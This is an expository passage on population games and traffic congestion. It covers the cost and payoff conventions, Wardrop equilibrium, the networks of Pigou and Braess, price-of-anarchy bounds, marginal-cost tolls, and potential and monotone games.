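In many applications, analysts already measure something people want less of. In 1952 the transport researcher J. G. Wardrop described traffic equilibrium in terms of journey times, which are equal on all routes in use and longer on the others. An influential 1956 book by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten used the principle that "traffic follows shortest routes in terms of average cost", as Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) recount. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) describes how planners calibrate travel-time functions from historical data and convert tolls into time using travellers' average value of time. At 15 euros an hour, a toll of 3 euros counts as 12 minutes. Sandholm models the same situation with payoffs, so he has to define a route's payoff as the negative of its delay.

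Minutes can also serve as costs when they don't accurately measure how much people mind a delay. A commuter may mind the fortieth minute of a trip more than the first, but she still prefers the shorter of two certain delays, so the equilibrium is the same. This no longer holds if the model adds tolls to delays or if delays are uncertain. Correa and Stier-Moses mention extensions for both cases.

A common unit also lets analysts add up costs across people. Paul and colleagues give each automated vehicle an altruism angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. The vehicle minimises cos θ times its own cost plus sin θ times the cost that its choice of lane adds for all traffic. The two terms can be added because both measure delay. Payoffs in negative minutes could be added in the same way, so this advantage comes from the common unit rather than the sign.

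The biological reason for using costs is weaker. It is natural to speak of a mutant's "survival cost", but fitness usually combines losses and gains. In the contests that Maynard Smith and Price simulated, an animal could gain 60 points by winning and lose 100 through injury, so neither sign convention is more natural than the other.

Costs are also the convention in some fields. Computer scientists often state games as cost-minimisation problems, as do researchers in online learning, who study algorithms that choose repeatedly and see the results only afterwards. Avramopoulos (2016) starts from online learning in *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*. The field's standard measure of performance is regret, the algorithm's total cost minus that of the best single action in hindsight. Hedge, one of the field's best-known algorithms, multiplies the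 weight on each option by exp(−αc_i), where c_i is the option's cost and α sets the speed of learning, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two options start with equal weights and cost 1 and 2, and α = ln 2, Hedge halves the first weight and quarters the second, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. Payoffs of −1 and −2, with the minus sign in the formula removed, give the same weights.

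The third reason is mathematical. Variational inequalities became a standard tool for traffic problems through two papers on costs that depend on one another. Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, wanted a theory for towns, where the delay at a junction depends on the traffic on the streets that cross there. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, considered two-way streets and different modes of transport on one road. She used variational inequalities to prove that an equilibrium exists and to design an algorithm that finds it. As *Network Economics* explains, no equivalent minimisation problem exists when costs interact asymmetrically, so analysts could not use ordinary optimisation.

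Chen and colleagues give an example with three routes whose traffic lights favour some streams over others. The delay on each route is twice its own share of the traffic, plus three times the next route's share, plus the previous route's share, with route 1 following route 3. With a third of the traffic on each route, every delay is 2, so (y − x)·c(x) = 0 for every y and the state is an equilibrium. In their simulation, drivers who keep switching to the quickest route spiral towards this state.

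When the costs are the partial derivatives of a convex function, finding an equilibrium is the same as minimising that function, and standard minimisation software can use the cost vector directly. Game dynamics then correspond to known algorithms, such as the Frank–Wolfe method. In traffic models, this method holds costs fixed at their current values, finds the lowest-cost routes, and moves a fraction of the traffic onto them. Correa and Stier-Moses reported in 2010 that most commercial traffic software used it. Chen and colleagues point out that the best response dynamic, in which agents who reconsider switch to the lowest-cost strategy, is a continuous version of this method.

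In the cost form, distance from equilibrium can also be measured simply, as the average cost minus the lowest cost, x·c(x) − min c_i(x). This gap is zero only at an equilibrium. In the town with 80% of families at the pool, it is 6.0 − 4.4 = 1.6. Chen and colleagues prove that if costs are monotone, the gap shrinks under the best response dynamic at least as fast as e^(−t), where t is time. Monotone roughly means that using a strategy more raises its cost relative to the others.

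None of this mathematics requires costs. *Finite composite games* (2015) credits Smith and Dafermos with the variational inequality and writes it in payoffs. *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* (2025) also writes it in payoffs, even for populations restricted to a subset of the simplex. Park and colleagues use both payoffs and costs in an engineering example. Electricity users respond to payoffs equal to the negative of the slope of a cost function, and the unique equilibrium minimises that cost. Using costs throughout avoids a minus sign in each of these cases, which makes mistakes less likely when theorems and software assume minimisation.

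### The case for payoffs

Payoffs in population games take their meaning from expected utility in economics and reproductive success in biology. If either is written as a cost, the reader must reverse the sign to interpret it. The same is true in games about benefits, such as Sandholm's model of searching for trading partners.

Payoffs also remain common in engineering. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026), for example, considers a coordinator who designs payoffs to steer a population towards a desirable equilibrium, and it treats congestion games in terms of payoffs too.

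Avramopoulos returned to payoffs in a 2016 paper, which defines a population game as a pair (X, F) and explains evolutionary stability through fitness. He calls the maximising and minimising perspectives equivalent and uses both, writing states in capital letters when agents maximise and in small letters when they minimise. He switches back to costs to compare Hedge with gradient descent, an algorithm that minimises a function by stepping downhill, and to analyse traffic routing in networks, where he considers costs particularly appropriate.

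Paul and colleagues go the other way, defining their game in costs J and then converting to payoffs u = −J to show that its equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. Their potential function also follows the payoff convention. Its slope is J^B − J^S, the gain from staying in the lane, so the potential is highest at equilibrium. In Avramopoulos's cost games, the slopes of the potential function are the costs themselves, so agents who switch to lower-cost strategies reduce the potential. A reader who combines results from the two papers must first reverse the sign of one potential.

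## Congestion games

In the town with a pool and a park, each strategy uses a different place. On a road network the strategies overlap, since two commuters on different routes may share a bridge and slow each other down. A congestion game describes this overlap and is the standard example of a population game written with costs.

### Links, routes and loads

The model has a finite set of links, such as road segments. A route is a set of links leading from an origin to a destination, and each route is a strategy. Drivers with the same origin and destination form one population, whose mass is the amount of traffic between the two places.

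At a state x, the load u_a on link a is the total mass of drivers whose routes include that link. A link cost function t_a gives the time needed to cross link a when its load is u_a. The cost of a route is the sum over its links:

c_i(x) = Σ t_a(u_a), summed over the links a in route i.

Suppose 30% of commuters cross a bridge and take the north road, 20% cross the same bridge and take the south road, and the rest use a tunnel. The load on the bridge is 0.5. If some of the tunnel users move to the bridge and the south road, the trip by the north road gets slower too, although the north road carries no more traffic.

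The total cost x·c(x) is the time that all drivers together spend travelling. It equals the sum over links Σ u_a t_a(u_a), so it depends only on the loads.

Link costs are normally continuous, nonnegative and nondecreasing. Sandholm notes that highway costs are typically also convex, because delay barely changes until a road becomes congested and then rises quickly. Links can also represent technical standards that improve as more people adopt them, in which case link costs fall as the load increases.

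### Wardrop's criterion

Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, wanted to predict how traffic would divide after a change to the road system. Planners usually assumed some speed for each new road and assigned every vehicle to the quickest route. But speeds depend on flows, so the rerouted traffic would change the speeds the forecast relied on.

Wardrop compared two criteria for dividing traffic among routes. The first requires equal journey times on all the routes in use, and less time on these than a single vehicle would need on any unused route. The second requires the lowest possible average journey time. He thought the first criterion quite likely to hold in practice, since traffic should settle where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". He admitted that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the road, but found these hard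 to include.

In Wardrop's model, route i takes b_i/(1 − q_i/p_i) minutes when its flow is q_i, where b_i is the time on the empty route and p_i is the flow at which the time becomes infinite. Suppose 150 vehicles an hour choose between a route with b = 10 and p = 100 and another with b = 15 and p = 200. Both routes take 26.7 minutes when 62.5 vehicles an hour use the first and 87.5 use the second. The average time is lowest, at 26.2 minutes, when about 56.5 use the first and 93.5 use the second. Wardrop also found only a small difference between the equal time and the lowest average in his own example with three routes.

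When routes are the strategies, the equal-times criterion is the Nash equilibrium condition of the population game, which requires every strategy in use to have the same cost and no unused strategy to have a lower one. Wardrop's wording is slightly stricter and requires unused routes to be slower than those in use. The modern definition of a Wardrop equilibrium also allows them to be equally fast. Without this change, Pigou's example below would have no equilibrium.

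The economists Martin Beckmann and Bartlett McGuire and the mathematician Christopher Winsten were working on the same problem at about the same time. Their *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* appeared as a RAND report in 1955 and as a Yale University Press book in 1956. They showed that if each link's cost increases with its own load, the equilibrium solves an optimisation problem whose objective is what game theorists now call a potential function. They also let the number of trips fall as the cost of travel rises. According to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics*, the book received eight favourable reviews, but no reviewer saw the importance of the optimisation result, and researchers took more than a decade to notice it.

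### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, the economist A. C. Pigou discussed a choice between two roads. In the modern version, one unit of traffic chooses between road 1, which always costs 1, and road 2, which costs x when its load is x.

This is the continuum version of the earlier example with ten drivers. At its only equilibrium everyone takes road 2, so each driver's cost is 1 and the total cost is also 1. When a share x takes road 2, the total cost is

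(1 − x)·1 + x·x = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The equilibrium therefore costs 4/3 as much as the optimum.

Nobody is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium, because drivers on road 1 still have a cost of 1 and drivers on road 2 have a cost of 1/2. But the optimum is unstable because each driver on road 1 could halve her cost by switching to road 2. If they all switched, the saving would disappear.

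### Braess's network

Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a simple version. One unit of traffic goes from s to t, either through v or through w. The links from s to v and from w to t each have a cost equal to their load, and the links from v to t and from s to w each have a constant cost of 1. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and each driver's cost is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5.

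Now add a free link from v to w. It creates a third route, s–v–w–t, which uses both congestible links and avoids both fixed costs. Let x_v, x_w and x_m be the shares of drivers who go through v only, through w only, and over the new link. The costs are

- via v only: (x_v + x_m) + 1
- via w only: 1 + (x_w + x_m)
- via the new link: (x_v + x_m) + (x_w + x_m) = 1 + x_m

The route via v costs x_v more than the new one, and the route via w costs x_w more, so anyone on an old route would gain by switching. At the only equilibrium, everyone uses the new link and has a cost of 2. A driver who switched back alone would also have a cost of 2, and so would gain nothing. The optimum is the old half-and-half split, with a total cost of 1.5, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is again 4/3.

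Braess's own network, described in the English translation *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), is less extreme. Two links cost 10 times their load, two cost 50 plus their load, and the connecting link costs 10 plus its load. With six units of traffic, each driver's cost is 83 without the connecting link and 92 with it. The effect depends on the amount of traffic. With two units, everyone uses the connecting link at a cost of 52, compared with 61 without it. With 20 units, nobody uses it and the cost is 160 either way.

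Braess wrote that his approach differed significantly from a game-theoretic one, but his "critical flow" meets exactly the equilibrium condition of the population game. On his web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, he calls the effect counterintuitive but not a real paradox, since an equilibrium and an optimum are different. A similar effect may occur on real roads. Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij (2026) mention in *The Price of Anarchy* that traffic flow across Seoul improved after the city closed a major highway to revitalise the area along a stream.

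### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy of a game is the total cost at its worst equilibrium divided by the least possible total cost. For a class of games, it is the supremum of these ratios. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed this kind of worst-case comparison in 1999. In a continuum congestion game with nondecreasing link costs, all equilibria have the same total cost.

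Pigou's example has a ratio of 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network does worse if every link cost is affine, meaning that t_a(u) = α_a u + β_a with α_a and β_a nonnegative. A shorter proof starts from the variational inequality. Let u be the equilibrium loads, v the optimal loads, and C the total cost. The inequality (y − x)·c(x) ≥ 0 means that moving the population to another state, with all costs fixed at their equilibrium values, cannot reduce the total. In terms of loads,

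C(u) = Σ t_a(u_a) u_a ≤ Σ t_a(u_a) v_a.

Adding and subtracting the true cost at the optimum turns the right side into

C(v) + Σ [t_a(u_a) − t_a(v_a)] v_a.

Each bracket equals α_a(u_a − v_a), so each term in the sum is α_a(u_a − v_a)v_a. For a given u_a, this is largest when v_a is half of u_a, and it is then α_a u_a²/4. Since β_a is nonnegative, this is at most a quarter of u_a t_a(u_a). Therefore

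C(u) ≤ C(v) + C(u)/4,

and so C(u) ≤ (4/3)C(v).

The proof does not use the shape of the network or the number of origins and destinations, so the bound is the same for a city as for two roads. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses explain the factor of one quarter geometrically in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. The term α_a(u_a − v_a)v_a is the area of a rectangle inside a triangle, and this rectangle covers at most half the triangle. The triangle covers at most half of a larger rectangle with area u_a t_a(u_a).

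The bound also limits Braess's effect. If all traffic has the same origin and destination and link costs are affine, closing roads can cut each driver's equilibrium cost by at most a quarter, because no equilibrium on the remaining roads has a lower total cost than the optimum on the full network. Roughgarden and Tardos apply this result to a weight hanging from strings and springs. Cutting a taut string can make the weight rise, but no set of cuts can raise it by more than a quarter of its original distance from the support.

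### Steeper link costs

The proof used the affine form of the costs only to obtain the constant 1/4. For other link costs, Correa and colleagues replace 1/4 with β, the largest possible value of [t(u) − t(v)]v / [t(u)u], and the bound becomes 1/(1 − β). If link costs are polynomials of degree at most d with nonnegative coefficients, β = d/(d + 1)^(1 + 1/d).

Pigou's network attains this bound for every d if road 2 has cost function x^d. The equilibrium puts everyone on road 2 at a cost of 1, but the optimal cost falls as d rises, because moving a few drivers off road 2 reduces its cost more when d is large.

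| Degree d | Share on road 2 at the optimum | Least total cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3.51 |

The ratio grows without limit, roughly in proportion to d/ln d, so no single bound on it covers all nondecreasing link costs. Roughgarden and Tardos showed instead that, for all such costs, the total cost of the equilibrium is at most that of the optimum for twice as much traffic on the same network. With affine costs, 5/4 times as much traffic is enough. In Pigou's example, the optimum for 1.25 units of traffic puts 0.5 on road 2 and 0.75 on road 1. Its total cost is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the same as the equilibrium cost for one unit.

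Degree 4 matters most in practice, because transport engineers commonly model congestion with polynomials of that degree. The worst-case ratio is 2.151, but Correa and colleagues cite computational studies of several realistic road networks in which the largest ratio was 1.15. They point out that a rush-hour trip includes a large fixed part, the time it would take on an empty road, which causes no inefficiency. If the empty-road cost of every link is at least a fraction η of its equilibrium cost, the bound falls to 1/(1 − (1 − η)β).

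In 2005 figures, Los Angeles was the most congested American city, and rush-hour trips there took 1.75 times as long as trips on empty roads. If that ratio held on every link, the bound for degree 4 would be about 1.30. With the average ratio for very large urban areas, 1.48, it would be about 1.21. A particular network can be well below these upper limits.

### Marginal-cost tolls

An extra driver on a link with load u adds her own time, t(u), to the total cost and delays each of the u drivers already there by t′(u), so the link's marginal cost is t(u) + u·t′(u). At an optimum, every route in use has the lowest marginal cost, since otherwise moving a few drivers to a route with a lower one would reduce the total. If u·t(u) is convex on every link, the converse also holds, so the optimal flows are exactly the equilibrium flows of the same network with marginal costs in place of link costs,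 as Beckmann and colleagues recognised.

A toll of u·t′(u) on each link makes drivers face the marginal cost. Beckmann and colleagues called such charges "efficiency tolls", with each driver paying an amount "equal to his contribution to the total cost of others".

In Pigou's example the slope of road 2's cost is 1, so the toll is x, which is 1/2 at the optimum. Road 1 has a constant cost and needs no toll. With a fixed toll of 1/2, road 2 costs x + 1/2, so the two roads cost the same when x = 1/2, which is the optimal split.

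Each driver's cost including the toll is still 1, so the toll alone makes no driver better off. Half the drivers pay 1/2 each, which raises 1/4, exactly the reduction in total cost. If the authority shares this money equally among all drivers, everyone's net cost falls to 3/4. The payment doesn't change anyone's choice of road because it is the same on both roads.

Other tolls can also produce the optimum. In the simple version of Braess's network, marginal-cost tolls charge 1/2 on each of the two congestible links, so everyone pays 1/2. A toll of 1/2 on the new link alone also produces the optimum, and nobody pays it. The new route then costs 1.5 + x_m, while the routes via v and w cost 1 + x_v + x_m and 1 + x_w + x_m. If anyone used the new link, one of the old routes would carry less than half the traffic and so cost less than the new route. In equilibrium, therefore, nobody uses the new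 link.

These calculations measure tolls in units of time, which is harder to do when drivers value time differently. Beckmann and colleagues had already analysed tolls for such drivers on two roads.

Even without a toll, drivers might take some account of others. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, supposes that each player gives weight r to her marginal effect on total cost and weight 1 − r to her own cost. In Pigou's example, drivers then act as if road 2 cost (1 + r)x, and a share 1/(1 + r) of them take it. With r = 1/2 the total cost is 7/9. In continuum congestion games a higher r never raises the total cost at equilibrium. With finitely many players it sometimes does, and the price of anarchy for linear costs can also rise with r.

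### Rosenthal's finite version

Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, objected to modeling drivers as continuous flows, because a driver cannot be split between routes. In his model, n individuals each choose a route, and the cost of a link depends on how many people use it. As in the earlier example with ten drivers, a player considering a new link must count herself among its users.

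Rosenthal proved that such a game always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. He adds up each link's costs at 1 user, 2 users and so on, up to its current number of users, then sums the results over all links. When one player changes route, this total changes by exactly as much as her own cost, so a choice of routes that minimises the total is an equilibrium. The result depends on each player controlling a single vehicle. Rosenthal gives an example in which a dispatcher sends out two vehicles and wants to minimise the sum of their costs, and there is no equilibrium without randomising.

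The finite and continuous models can have very different equilibria. In another of Rosenthal's examples, six drivers start at the same place and go to six different destinations. Each has a private direct road, which costs 40 times the square of its load, and an indirect route over a shared road, which costs 7 plus the shared road's load. In the continuous model, each driver's traffic splits evenly between the two routes, so the shared road carries a load of 3 and both routes cost 10. In the finite game, all six drivers take the shared road at a cost of 13 each, because switching to the direct road would cost a driver 40. The difference arises because only one driver goes to each destination. If 100 small drivers, each with a weight of 1/100, went to each destination, an even split would be an equilibrium of the finite game too.

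The price of anarchy is also higher with finitely many players. For affine link costs it is exactly 5/2, compared with 4/3 in the continuum. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C. The links from A to B, A to C, B to C and C to B each have a cost equal to their number of users, and the links from B to A and C to A have zero cost. One player travels from A to B, one from A to C, one from B to C and one from C to B. If each takes the direct link, the total cost is 4. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to go through the third place. The two players who start at A then have a cost of 3 each, and the others 2 each, for a total of 10.

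Roughgarden proves the upper bound in nearly the same way as the 4/3 result. Suppose a link has z users at equilibrium and y at the optimum. A player who switches to her optimal route faces at most z + 1 users on each link, whereas a member of a continuum would face z. For whole numbers, y(z + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². The equilibrium cost is therefore at most 5/3 of the optimal cost plus 1/3 of itself, so it is at most 5/2 of the optimal cost.

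Since the argument uses the equilibrium condition only once, the same bound holds for mixed and correlated equilibria. It also holds for the average cost over time when players adjust by any method whose average regret goes to zero. This matters because real drivers may never settle on an equilibrium.

### Is a congestion game a normal-form game?

Rosenthal's version of a congestion game is a normal-form game. It has a finite list of players, a finite set of routes for each, and a cost to each player for every combination of routes. A table could list all of these costs, but the link cost functions describe them much more briefly.

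The continuum version is not a normal-form game, because it has no finite list of players and no single driver can change anyone else's cost. Milchtaich defines strategic games more broadly, allowing infinitely many players, but he still defines population games separately.

A continuum congestion game can have the same costs as random matching in a normal-form game. Suppose one unit of traffic has a single origin and destination, and each link a has the affine cost α_a x_a + β_a when a share x_a of the traffic uses it. Each route's cost is then linear in the route shares. It equals the expected cost of that route when drivers meet in random pairs and a driver's cost is the sum of β_a over the links on her route, plus α_a for every link she shares with her opponent. In Pigou's example, a driver on road 1 has a cost of 1 against any opponent, while a driver on road 2 has a cost of 1 if her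 opponent is also on road 2 and 0 otherwise.

Pigou's matrix game has the same equilibrium whether two players play it once or a population plays it, but the inefficiency differs. When two players play it once, their total cost is 2 if both take road 2 and 1 if they take different roads, so the price of anarchy is 2. In the population, drivers who choose independently cannot make sure that every pair splits up, and their lowest possible average cost is 3/4.

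Link costs of higher degree require random matching in groups larger than two. Route costs of degree 4, like those transport engineers use, would require groups of five.

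## Potential games and monotone costs

Beckmann and colleagues showed in 1956 that when drivers on a congested network each try to shorten only their own trip, the resulting equilibrium minimises a single function of the traffic. This is because the costs are all slopes of one function, and a route that gains users becomes more costly relative to the route they left. Some population games have only one of these properties, and others have neither.

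### Potential functions

A potential function for a game with costs is a function f of the population state x that changes at the rate c_j(x) − c_i(x) per unit of mass when a small mass of agents moves from any strategy i to any other strategy j. Agents who switch to lower-cost strategies therefore lower f. If the game is defined with payoffs instead of costs, the sign reverses, and agents who switch to higher-payoff strategies raise f.

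In the town where the pool costs 8x_1 and the park costs 4 + 2x_2, one potential is f(x) = 4x_1² + 4x_2 + x_2². It equals 3.4 when 80% of families are at the pool, and falls to its minimum of 3.2 at the equilibrium, where 60% are.

In the simplest case, a potential is a function f with ∂f/∂x_i = c_i for every strategy i. If the costs have continuous derivatives, such a function exists exactly when ∂c_i/∂x_j = ∂c_j/∂x_i for every pair of strategies. Sandholm interprets this condition as a symmetry between externalities, the effects agents have on one another. One more user of j must raise the cost of i by as much as one more user of i raises the cost of j. The condition fails if an extra lorry delays each cyclist by a minute while an extra cyclist delays each lorry by a second.

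This test adds agents without removing any, so it needs costs for states outside the simplex. It can also reject a game that does have a potential when the population is fixed. In 2009 Sandholm gave a test that uses only switches. For any three strategies i, j and k, add up

- the effect on c_i of a switch from k to j,
- the effect on c_j of a switch from i to k, and
- the effect on c_k of a switch from j to i.

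A one-population game has a potential exactly when this sum is always zero. With two strategies the sum is always zero, so every two-strategy game of this kind has a potential, including one in which a fixed number of travellers choose between lorries and bicycles.

For random matching with matrix A, the test becomes A_12 + A_23 + A_31 = A_13 + A_32 + A_21. In rock-paper-scissors, where the payoff is w for a win and −l for a loss, one side is −3l and the other is 3w, so the game has no potential for any positive w and l.

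The example by Chen and colleagues, with three routes and unequal traffic lights, is the same game as Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1, where routes 1, 2 and 3 stand for Rock, Paper and Scissors. The delay on route 1 is 2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3, which equals 2 + x_2 − x_3 because the shares sum to one. Apart from the constant, this is the negative of Rock's payoff.

### Beckmann's function

On a road network where each link's cost depends only on its own load, the symmetry test always succeeds. An extra driver on route j slows route i only on the links that both routes use, by the sum of t_a′(u_a) over those links. An extra driver on route i slows route j by the same sum. The potential is Beckmann's function,

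f(x) = Σ ∫ t_a(z) dz, summed over all links a, with each integral running from 0 to the load u_a.

This holds because adding a small mass of drivers to route i raises the load on each of its links by that mass, so the integral for link a grows at the rate t_a(u_a). Summing these rates over the links of the route gives c_i(x).

If every link cost is nondecreasing in its load, each integral has a nondecreasing slope and is therefore a convex function of the load. Loads are linear in x, so f is convex too, and the equilibria are exactly its minimisers. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so f(y) ≥ f(x) + (y − x)·c(x). If x is an equilibrium, the last term is nonnegative by the variational inequality, so f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y. Conversely, if x minimises f, moving from x towards any feasible y cannot decrease f, so x satisfies the variational inequality (y − x)·c(x) ≥ 0 for every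 y.

The converse, that every minimizer of Beckmann's function f is an equilibrium, does not need convexity. Suppose two technical standards each cost 1 − x_i, where x_i is the share of people using standard i, so that each improves as more people adopt it. f has its minimum, 0.5, when everyone uses the same standard, and both of those states are equilibria. An even split is also an equilibrium, but f has its maximum there, 0.75.

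Beckmann's function differs from the total cost, Σ u_a t_a(u_a). If the drivers on a link arrive one after another, the integral adds up the delay each driver meets on arrival but leaves out the extra delay that later arrivals cause that driver. Total cost includes both. In Pigou's example, f is 1 − x + x²/2, which is lowest when everyone takes road 2, while total cost is lowest at an even split. In the simple version of Braess's network, moving everyone from the old routes to the new link lowers f from 1.25 to 1 but raises total cost from 1.5 to 2.

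If every link cost has the form a·u^η with the same η, the potential f is the total cost divided by η + 1, so the equilibrium is optimal. Sandholm attributes this result to a 1969 paper by Dafermos and Sparrow. *Network Economics* credits the same paper with the terms "user-optimization" and "system-optimization" for Wardrop's two criteria. For affine costs, f lies between half the total cost and the total cost. Because the equilibrium minimises f, its total cost is at most twice the optimum. This bound is weaker than the 4/3 bound but follows from the potential alone.

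Prices can make total cost, x·c(x), the potential of a game. If each user of strategy i pays a charge equal to the cost she imposes on everyone, Σ_j x_j ∂c_j/∂x_i, her cost including the charge is the partial derivative of x·c(x) with respect to x_i. Marginal-cost road tolls are an example, but Sandholm's construction also works in games that have no potential before the charges.

### Potentials of finite games

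Rosenthal's sum for finite congestion games is a discrete version of Beckmann's function. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined a potential for finite games in general as a function P that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. Equivalently, each player's payoff is P plus a term that depends only on the other players' strategies.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 has such a potential. It is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. The potential is highest where the players' combined payoff is lowest, so it measures incentives and not welfare.

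Monderer and Shapley's definition uses differences because a single player's move changes the state by a whole step, while the population version uses slopes because one agent in a continuum doesn't change the state at all. The ten-driver version of Pigou's example shows how the two connect. Rosenthal's sum, divided by ten, is 0.56 with eight drivers on road 2 and 0.55 with either nine or ten, which is why nine and ten are both equilibria. As the number of drivers grows, the sum divided by that number approaches Beckmann's integral, which reaches its only minimum, 0.5, when everyone takes road 2.

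In a finite potential game, any chain of single-player improvements must end, because the potential P rises at every step and has only finitely many values. Milchtaich proves a counterpart for population games with suitably smooth potentials. If agents switch gradually, the gains from their own switches add up to the change in the potential, whatever order they switch in.

### Payoffs or only payoff differences

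Sandholm (2001, 2015) defines a potential as a function whose partial derivatives equal the payoffs, ∂f/∂x_i = F_i, for all nonnegative vectors x, including those that do not sum to one. Milchtaich's definition uses only slopes along lines inside the set of states, so only differences between payoffs have to match differences between partial derivatives. Each payoff can differ from the corresponding partial derivative by an amount that varies with the state, as long as it is the same for every strategy.

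The 2 × 2 game Hawk-Dove has a potential under Milchtaich's definition but not under Sandholm's. With V = 2 and D = 4, the payoffs are F_H = 2x_D − x_H and F_D = x_D. One more Dove raises Hawk's payoff by 2, while one more Hawk leaves Dove's payoff unchanged, so the game fails the symmetry test. Under Milchtaich's definition, the function −½(x_H² + x_D²) is a potential, because each payoff exceeds the corresponding slope by the same amount, 2x_D. Milchtaich concludes that a symmetric 2 × 2 game has a potential in Sandholm's sense only if the two players always get equal payoffs.

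That conclusion depends on how one writes the payoffs. On the simplex, Hawk's payoff also equals 2 − 3x_H. With this form, neither strategy's payoff depends on the other's share, so the test succeeds. Sandholm's 2009 paper, which Milchtaich does not cite, proves that payoffs can be rewritten to pass the test whenever their differences have a potential, and it bases its definition on those differences. For 2 × 2 games, then, Milchtaich's definition is wider only than Sandholm's earlier definition with payoffs extended as Ax.

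The difference is more substantial for games outside Sandholm's framework. In Milchtaich's congestion game, every user can have her own taste for each resource, so there may be infinitely many types. The game's potential is users' average benefit from their choices, according to their own tastes, minus Beckmann's function.

The stricter definition is still useful when the number of participants can change. Suppose animals in the Hawk-Dove game can also stay away, and an animal gets 0 if either it or its opponent does so. Payoff levels now matter, and 2x_D − x_H no longer always equals 2 − 3x_H, because x_H and x_D need not sum to one. With staying away as a third strategy, the two sides of the matrix test are 2 and 0, so the game has no potential.

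### Contractive games and monotone costs

A population game is contractive if (y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y. Substituting c = −F gives

(y − x)·(c(y) − c(x)) ≥ 0.

For a single road with cost t, the condition becomes (v − u)(t(v) − t(u)) ≥ 0, which means that t never falls as the road's load rises. A vector cost function that satisfies the general condition is called monotone. If the costs have a potential f, they are monotone exactly when f is convex.

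For a congestion game, let u and v be the link loads at x and y. The left side becomes Σ (v_a − u_a)(t_a(v_a) − t_a(u_a)). If no link's cost falls as its load rises, every term is nonnegative, so the game is contractive.

The name refers to the fact that if two populations each followed their payoff vectors as closely as the simplex allows, the distance between their states would never grow. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) uses the older name "stable games" and describes the condition as self-defeating externalities, meaning that when agents switch strategies, the payoffs of the strategies they adopt improve no more than the payoffs of those they abandon. In Hawk-Dove, when a few animals change from Hawk to Dove, Dove's payoff rises because there are fewer Hawks to meet, but Hawk's payoff rises three times as much.

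Hofbauer and Sandholm trace the idea of monotone costs partly to transport papers by Smith and Dafermos, who allowed one stream of traffic to delay another more than it is delayed in return. Much of what Beckmann and colleagues derived from convexity still holds when costs are monotone, even without a potential.

The three-route example shows how much asymmetry the condition allows. Suppose a route's own traffic adds a times its share to the delay (a = 2 in the original example). Then (y − x)·(c(y) − c(x)) equals (a − 2) times the sum of the squared changes in the shares. The costs are therefore monotone if a is at least 2, and strictly monotone if a is greater than 2. At a = 1.5, each route still slows down as its own traffic grows, but the other streams affect its delay enough that the costs are not monotone. The game has no potential for any value of a.

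Symmetry is also less robust than monotonicity. Sandholm points out that a slight change to a game with a strictly concave potential will probably destroy the potential but leave the game strictly contractive. An analyst who estimates delays from data may therefore be able to confirm that costs are monotone, but exact symmetry has to come from the model's structure.

### Why the equilibria form a convex set

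If x is an equilibrium, then (y − x)·c(x) ≥ 0 for every y. Adding the monotonicity condition gives (y − x)·c(y) ≥ 0 for every y, which is Minty's inequality. For each fixed y, this inequality is linear in x, so the states that satisfy it form the intersection of a half-space with the simplex, which is convex. The set of states that satisfy the inequality for every y is the intersection of these convex sets, so it is also convex.

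Every state in the intersection is also an equilibrium. Applying Minty's inequality at x + ε(y − x), dividing by ε, and letting ε go to zero gives (y − x)·c(x) ≥ 0 by continuity. *Junction interactions and monotonicity in traffic assignment* (Smith, 1982) proves the convexity result for road networks from monotonicity and continuity conditions that can be checked one junction at a time. *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment* shows that when costs are monotone, drivers who keep moving to lower-cost routes approach the set of equilibria.

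If the inequality is strict for all x ≠ y, there is only one equilibrium, because adding the equilibrium conditions at two different equilibria would contradict the inequality. Strictly increasing link costs do not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose a trip has two stages, each with a choice between two roads, and the cost of each road equals its load. At equilibrium, every road carries half the traffic. But the drivers who take the first road in stage one can split in any proportion between the two roads in stage two, as long as the other drivers keep the loads equal. The equilibria therefore form a line segment in the space of route shares, although the loads are unique.

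### Evolutionarily stable states with nonlinear payoffs

Contractiveness is a condition on every pair of states, but a single state x is evolutionarily stable if Minty's inequality holds strictly at nearby states. In terms of the payoffs F, this means (y − x)·F(y) < 0 for every y ≠ x close to x.

Adding the inequalities as before shows that an equilibrium x of a strictly contractive game satisfies this condition at every y ≠ x, so x is globally evolutionarily stable.

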